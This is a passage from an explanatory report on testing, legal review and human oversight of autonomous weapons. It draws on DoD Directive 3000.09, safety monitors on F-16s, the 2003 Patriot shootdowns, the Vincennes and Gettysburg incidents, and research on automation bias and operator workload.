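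The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires both quick fixes and retesting, which can conflict. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that staff can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Changes made after initial operational testing need appropriate testing of their own to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for any new operating states, and some changes to how the system moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again. The directive doesn't say how many trials are enough, or what a unit should do while it waits for the results.

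### Monitors that can overrule the software

Aircraft engineers have a way to use software that is too complex to test fully. The software controls the aircraft most of the time, while a simple monitor watches a few measurable quantities, such as height and speed. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a basic backup. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup much more thoroughly than the complex software, and can sometimes prove mathematically that they will keep the aircraft within its limits.

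The US Air Force has been fitting a system of this kind to its F-16s since 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had blacked out. The system overrides a person instead of a learned controller, but the principle is the same because the monitor relies on the jet's predicted path, regardless of who or what is flying.

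The Air Force and DARPA have also flown learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with built-in safety limits and human pilots on board who could take over. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, working up to simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Even if they had not intervened on any of the 21 flights, that would support only the claim that intervention is needed on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights didn't all test the same version.

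A monitor on a weapon could enforce limits on area, time and the number of attacks. It should have its own navigation to guard against spoofing. It couldn't tell whether a truck was military, because that requires the complex recognition software that made a monitor necessary. Arkin's ethical governor has the same weakness.

The backup also has to work quickly. When SpaceX's Starship rocket went out of control on its first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard safety system fired its destruct charges, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 100 metres a second would cover 4 kilometres, enough to cross the search box in the earlier example from one long side to the other.

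### Who has to approve the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". It doesn't specify a method, and relatively few states have published a procedure. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A lawyer who reviews a rifle can leave the duty of distinction to the soldier who will aim it. For an autonomous weapon, the false-match rate is part of the legal question, so the lawyer has to rely on test results.

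In the American system, legal review is one part of a longer process. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, Directive 3000.09 sets out these steps:

1. Before formal development, two under secretaries, one for policy and one for research and engineering, examine the design with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that it allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within set limits, takes account of risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
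2. The military service tests the weapon under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures, and analyses "unanticipated emergent behavior".
3. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review the weapon again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review, and confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.
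4. After fielding, the service retests the weapon when its software changes. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can require two more senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though they still need testing, legal review and ordinary approval. Besides semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, the exemptions cover:

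- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects, such as missiles, in attacks that are too fast or too large for people to handle;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some jammers.

The first exemption makes sense, since such weapons have been used for decades and protect people who might otherwise die. The second is harder to justify, because the vessel has no crew to save and its supervisor may be hundreds of miles away on a link that can fail. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the operator of an uncrewed vessel's gun could stop it in time, and treat the exemption as doubtful if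 the gun keeps firing after the link drops.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the waiver clause sets no expiry date. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer check that both have been done.

The directive has no figures like those for landmines. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It does direct the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a number, nobody outside the review can tell whether 30 trials or 3,000 were considered sufficient. A single number would not suit every weapon, since a failed self-destruct matters less at sea than in a suburb, but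 officials could set one for each weapon and publish at least the method behind it.

It is unclear how often the process has been used. Breaking Defense reported that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. Either no programme had met the conditions for review in the policy's first seven years, or any that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking whether any weapons had gone through the review, but the Pentagon did not say. Human Rights Watch accepted at the time that the revised policy showed the department was serious about having a process, but called the policy an inadequate response to the risks. The written process is thorough, but there is almost no public evidence of how strictly officials apply it.

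### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress created the Pentagon's central testing office, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the fielding of weapons.

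The services do most of the testing, so the number of trials may not have fallen. But Directive 3000.09 relies on this office to oversee standards for realistic trials, approve test plans for the largest programmes and decide when a changed weapon needs more testing. With half the staff, it will probably have to examine fewer weapons or examine them less closely. The services want the weapons they test, which is a good reason to have an outside check.

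The overdue update to the directive had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The White House memorandum that ordered it in June directed agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test rigorously. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security, and called for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

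A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. He asked how the department would prevent friendly fire, and whether it had assessed the danger that adversaries would trigger accidents to turn allies against hosting American forces. Gallego was warning about what a new directive might do, and his letter isn't evidence that anyone has shortened a test. Congress may still set its own rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, though that approval doesn't make them law.

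Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to field these weapons faster. In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many such weapons could already skip the senior reviews if a person supervises them, so ordinary testing is their main check. He is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together, with a first operational date of 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones from a memo of 30 November, including career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none that concern testing.

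If the new command fielded a dozen designs and updated each one monthly, it would take 43,200 trials a year without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate was below 1 per cent after every update. The testing office could not run that many, even at its old size. Testers will have to decide which updates could affect a safeguard and focus their trials on those, and commanders will sometimes have to keep using older software until the results come in.

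## What operators and commanders must understand

A soldier who approves every shot can stop a bad attack without knowing much about the weapon, because he can see the target. When a rule selects the target, somebody has to predict before launch where the rule will select the right targets, and then notice if it stops doing so. Both tasks take more knowledge of the machine than approving shots does. Scharre similarly describes control over an autonomous system as requiring the operator to be able to predict how it will behave where he uses it, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it goes wrong.

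Buyers often expect that less skilled people can run automated systems. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls this one of the most common myths about automation. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, mainly on the US Army's Patriot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, largely because crews trusted a rule whose weaknesses they didn't know.

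### A Tornado with a dead transponder

Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification signal and got no reply, so they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

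According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had complied with their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Part of the problem was that the computer's criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. A jet descending towards the battery without replying could meet them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

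The Tornado didn't reply because its transponder had a fault. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Pilots had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew the transponder had failed. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had never loaded that code.

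The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they couldn't see which aircraft were flying in the wider area. The board thought they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, perhaps because he counts from a later point. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly.

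US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, which is more useful to a reviewer because repairing one transponder would not stop the rule from matching another jet with the same fault.

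The crew also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, against some 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 batteries watching, the board estimated that there had been millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. If there were five million and the computer erred once in a million, it would raise five false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than a third of all alarms would be false. The board thought that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq in 2003, missiles were few and friendly aircraft were many, so a symbol that crews had been taught to read as a missile could also be a coalition aircraft returning over Kuwait.

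### The launchers that came back to ready

After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to review the engagement first.

On 2 April a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White was heading back to its carrier from near Karbala. According to Hawley, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the Patriot missile's seeker found White's jet.

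In Central Command's different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, the command centre agreed, and a second battery then reported the same thing. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary didn't explain how a jet could pass for a much faster missile. Hawley's account is probably the better guide, because he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance and explains the mechanism. It leaves open whether the tactical director didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

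In Hawley's account, a precaution caused the launch because a man didn't have in mind what the system would do after his next order. In Central Command's account, the crews treated three matching reports as independent evidence, much as Ramos did in Khowst. Either mistake could happen with an autonomous weapon. The Army later replaced the standby precaution with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

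According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could mistake one kind of target for another, but this finding never reached operator training or tactics. Developers assumed that crews would compensate, and nobody tested that assumption. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

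### When the crew is wrong and the machine is right

Trusting the machine less would not have helped the crew of the USS Vincennes, because the ship's Aegis system had the right data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and climbed along a commercial route. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

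Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, thought that stress, "task fixation" and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The men expected an attack and interpreted the numbers to fit that expectation. The displays made this easier because they gave altitude as a number and did not show whether it was rising. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never got it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. This meant he would fire unless something proved the aircraft harmless. The Patriot crew in Kuwait in effect did the same with an aircraft that didn't reply.

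The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew disregarded correct readings. Training operators to avoid one of these errors can make the other more likely. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 contacts and gets 10 wrong. A suspicious operator corrects eight of the errors but also overrules 5 per cent of the 990 correct classifications, which adds about 50 new errors. If he can only hold fire, the new errors are missed targets. That may be acceptable over a town, but on a ship a missed target may be an incoming missile that sinks it.

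A more recent case shows how hard it is to notice that a safeguard has stopped working. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One crew ejected before the missile reached their jet, and a second missile passed within a plane-length or two of the other. The Navy's investigation, described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The identification system also had repeated faults. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", but the ship's team believed that both systems were working and that every friendly aircraft had landed.

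People decided to fire, but an autonomous weapon would have received the same incorrect labels. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch at the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had joined the operation three days earlier, and the group had sailed together for only two days in preparation. One official complained that they ticked off each exercise without a chance to try something else when it went wrong.

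### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It includes following bad advice and missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. Both groups had the same gauges. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges.

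In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

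If soldiers follow the same pattern, a half-day familiarisation course could leave a crew worse at checking a weapon than no course at all. That would be a good reason to judge a course by how crews perform afterwards rather than by attendance.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes experiments in which people decided whether to fire a drone's missile. Participants saw a quick series of images and had to remember which showed enemies and which showed civilians. After they made each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it.

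None of the participants in the drone experiment was a trained operator, and no lives were at stake. Soldiers might be more careful with a real weapon, but the Patriot crews were trained, and their training was part of why they trusted the machine. Participants in the drone experiment also had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. An operator who can pull up a second camera view has a much better chance of catching a mistake, if he has time to look.

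### Twelve seconds per decision

Suppose one operator supervises ten weapons and must approve each attack. Each weapon reports a match every two minutes, so the operator receives five a minute and has 12 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, he clears two a minute and the queue grows by three a minute. After ten minutes, 30 matches are waiting, and he will not get to the newest for another 15 minutes. A lorry travelling at 10 metres a second would be 9 kilometres away by then.

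The table shows how many weapons he could manage. It assumes that matches arrive at random, so that some come close together. If he is busy for a fraction b of the time, the average wait before he starts a 30-second check is

30 × b ÷ (2 × (1 − b)) seconds

| Weapons per operator | Average time between matches | Share of time spent checking | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|---|
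| 1 | 120 seconds | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 60 seconds | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 10 | 12 seconds | 250% | Keeps growing, by three matches a minute |

One operator can comfortably check matches from two weapons, and three is about the limit. With four weapons, checking four matches in two minutes takes the full two minutes, so if any arrive close together, he develops a backlog that he never clears. Ten weapons therefore need four operators for this job alone.

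The operator's workload also rises when the surroundings change. In the earlier example with extra lorries, rain and mud, the expected number of matches per search rose from about 1.2 to about 5. An operator who had been busy half the time with two weapons would now have more than twice as much work as he could do, and four in five of the matches would be wrong. He'd be tempted to cut each check to 12 seconds, probably by skipping the second camera view.

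A reviewer should find out what the weapon does if the operator doesn't answer. If it holds fire, an overloaded operator misses targets. If it attacks after a set delay, an overloaded operator approves every attack by default, and the weapon is in practice choosing its own targets. Missile defences often have to attack by default because there is too little time to wait for an answer, but a drone looking for lorries can usually wait.

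Too little work causes a different problem. On the desert road described earlier, about one match in 190 was false. At one check every 30 seconds, an operator would approve correct matches for more than an hour and a half between false ones, and would probably check the last less carefully than the first. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring an automated system to stay vigilant for long periods.

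### Predicting a weapon and explaining it

Officials often want weapons to be both predictable and explainable, but these are different properties. A weapon is predictable if its users know what it will do in given conditions, and explainable if someone can give the reasons for what it did. For example, a dog handler can usually predict what his dog will do without being able to explain why, while an engineer may be able to explain in detail a crash that nobody predicted.

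For a commander about to launch, predicting a weapon's errors matters more than explaining them. If trials show that its recognition system mistakes one excavator in ten for a tank when the ground is muddy, the commander can keep the weapon away from muddy building sites without knowing which part of the image causes the error.

The Tornado case shows that an explanation can be of little use on its own. Engineers had written down Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the criteria were clear. Anyone who compared them with the air base's landing procedures could have foreseen that a jet without a working transponder might meet them. Apparently nobody did, and the routes were drawn up without taking the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

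Explanations are still useful when they let people predict something new. The system the marines fooled had learned to detect walking. Once engineers knew this, they could guess that it would also miss a wounded man crawling away. Investigators also need explanations to fix the right fault and decide who is accountable for it.

Showing an operator an explanation may do harm, though. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from AI. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. If a weapon mislabels an excavator as a "tank" and draws a box round its tracks, an operator could easily accept the label because the tracks are real. A list of the conditions in which the weapon has gone wrong before would probably help the operator more.

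The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance because it shows which actions they must take and which the system will take, and that gives clear feedback on the system's status. An interface that met this standard would have warned the tactical director in 2003 that "ready" would cause the system to fire.

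### What to know before launch, and when to stop

Nobody involved in an attack needs to know everything about the weapon, but some facts can't be left to somebody else.

| Person | What to know before use | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Who else is in the area, how quickly that could change, and which weapons nobody can recall | A ceasefire starts in an hour. What can you still stop? |
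| Mission planner | Which version of the rules each weapon carries, and how old the records behind the no-strike list are | Headquarters changed the rules last night. Which weapons still have the old ones? |
| Operator | The current mode, what each command will trigger, what the weapon commonly mistakes for a target, and what it does when the link drops | The launchers are on standby in automatic mode. What happens if you return one to ready? |
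| Legal adviser | The conditions in which testers measured the false-match rate, and how today's differ | It rained all night. Does the approved figure still apply? |
| Technician | Which links and identification codes work today, and which faults the displays don't show | The screen shows no fault. How do you know the transponder is replying? |

A written test would catch some gaps, but people can memorise answers. Hawley reports that the Army's own investigators criticised Patriot training for rote drills and concluded that crews with so little preparation shouldn't be operating such a deadly system. A harder test is to show a crew 20 situations, some outside the weapon's operating conditions, and have them write down what the weapon will do before a simulator shows them. Examiners should count wrongly approved attacks separately from wrongly rejected ones, or a crew could pass by rejecting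 every attack.

Commanders can also test operators on the job. Airports insert pictures of fake bombs into X-ray images to check whether staff are paying attention. Software could similarly insert false matches into an operator's queue, provided it withdraws them before any weapon can act on an approval. If an operator rejects 29 in a row, that supports a catch rate above 90 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The test has to run with the number of weapons the operator will supervise in war, because results with one weapon prove little about performance with ten.

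Some signs should make an operator or commander stop the weapon first and look for the cause afterwards:

- It reports many more matches than the planners expected.
- A friendly track disappears or turns into an unknown one.
- The link or the identification system has failed, or has come back without anyone testing it.
- The weapon strikes something that nobody predicted it would match.
- The weather, the traffic or the orders have changed since the approval.
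- The operator can't say what the weapon will do next.

These signs are no use if the person who notices them has to ask permission to halt fire. Carrier flight decks, where a junior sailor can halt a landing, are a good model. Giving operators similar authority will cause some needless stops, and a stop might be fatal on a ship under attack, so commanders there may want to halt fire only in the direction of the doubtful track. They should settle that before an attack begins. Nobody in the Gettysburg's strike group ordered a ceasefire during the nearly five minutes they had after the radio call.

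### Can training keep the human check real?

Hawley believes prudent use is possible. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust a system and when to look more closely, to train on difficult cases that go beyond drills, and to work with designers before it is too late to change the design. He accepts that defence against a saturation missile attack must be near-autonomous, because operators who interfere too much would be overwhelmed.

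The Army took some of this advice. Its Patriot trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training substantially and still moved crews on before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued during tests of new software, especially when a test departed from the script.

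Better training is possible but slow to show results. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, tested a desktop course on 20 soldiers of a Patriot brigade, 11 of whom had been in their current jobs for six months or less. Scored against experts' decisions, the soldiers averaged 76 per cent on the beginners' problems and between 42 and 53 per cent on the three advanced scenarios. A couple of them disputed the experts' answers after giving low priority to a swarm of Harpys, the radar-hunting drones described earlier.

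After a little over two hours of training, the soldiers rated themselves significantly better in 6 of 11 areas. Those six didn't include acting to counter wrongly classified tracks, the skill that mattered most in 2003. The soldiers were also judging their own progress, and there was no comparison group. The results don't show that a crew with this training would have held fire on the Tornado, though the course may well be worth having.

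Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, doubt that the check still exists at all. They studied 28 air defence systems and disasters including Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns, and argue that decades of added automation have reduced the operator's role until human control is often nominal. In their view, operators meaningfully control an attack only if they understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output. Air defence operators often lack all three. Bode and Watts also fear that armies now treat this weak control as normal and will carry it over to new weapons.

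Disasters produce inquiries, but an operator who correctly overrules a machine may leave no trace outside a log, so nobody can work out from a list of accidents how often human checks succeed. Automation also isn't the main cause of every accident. When Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, Iran blamed a crew who had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, which made the airliner's heading appear more than 100 degrees off, and who then couldn't reach their commanders.

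Bode and Watts still seem right on their main point about fast weapons and large numbers of them. Training can teach a tactical director what happens when a launcher returns to ready, and a crew that jets sometimes look like missiles. But it can't give operators 30 seconds when they have only 12, or give an isolated battery a picture of the sky that its radio can't deliver. Where time or information is missing, the remedy is fewer weapons per operator, a better link or a tighter rule. If none of these is feasible, the operator's presence shouldn't count in the weapon's favour.

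The person at the controls tends to get the blame when something goes wrong. Army investigators recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who ordered the launch in 2003, because they believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought they were judging him in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that it would discipline nobody.

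A reviewer can treat the operator as one more safeguard with a failure rate, which avoids most of the argument about what makes human control meaningful. Testers should measure how many false matches ordinary crews catch when they supervise the planned number of weapons over the kind of communications link they can expect in war. They should also check whether the operator has any information that the weapon's sensors don't provide, because a person looking at the same misleading picture will often make the same mistake. Without such figures, it is safest to assume, as Hawley does, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.
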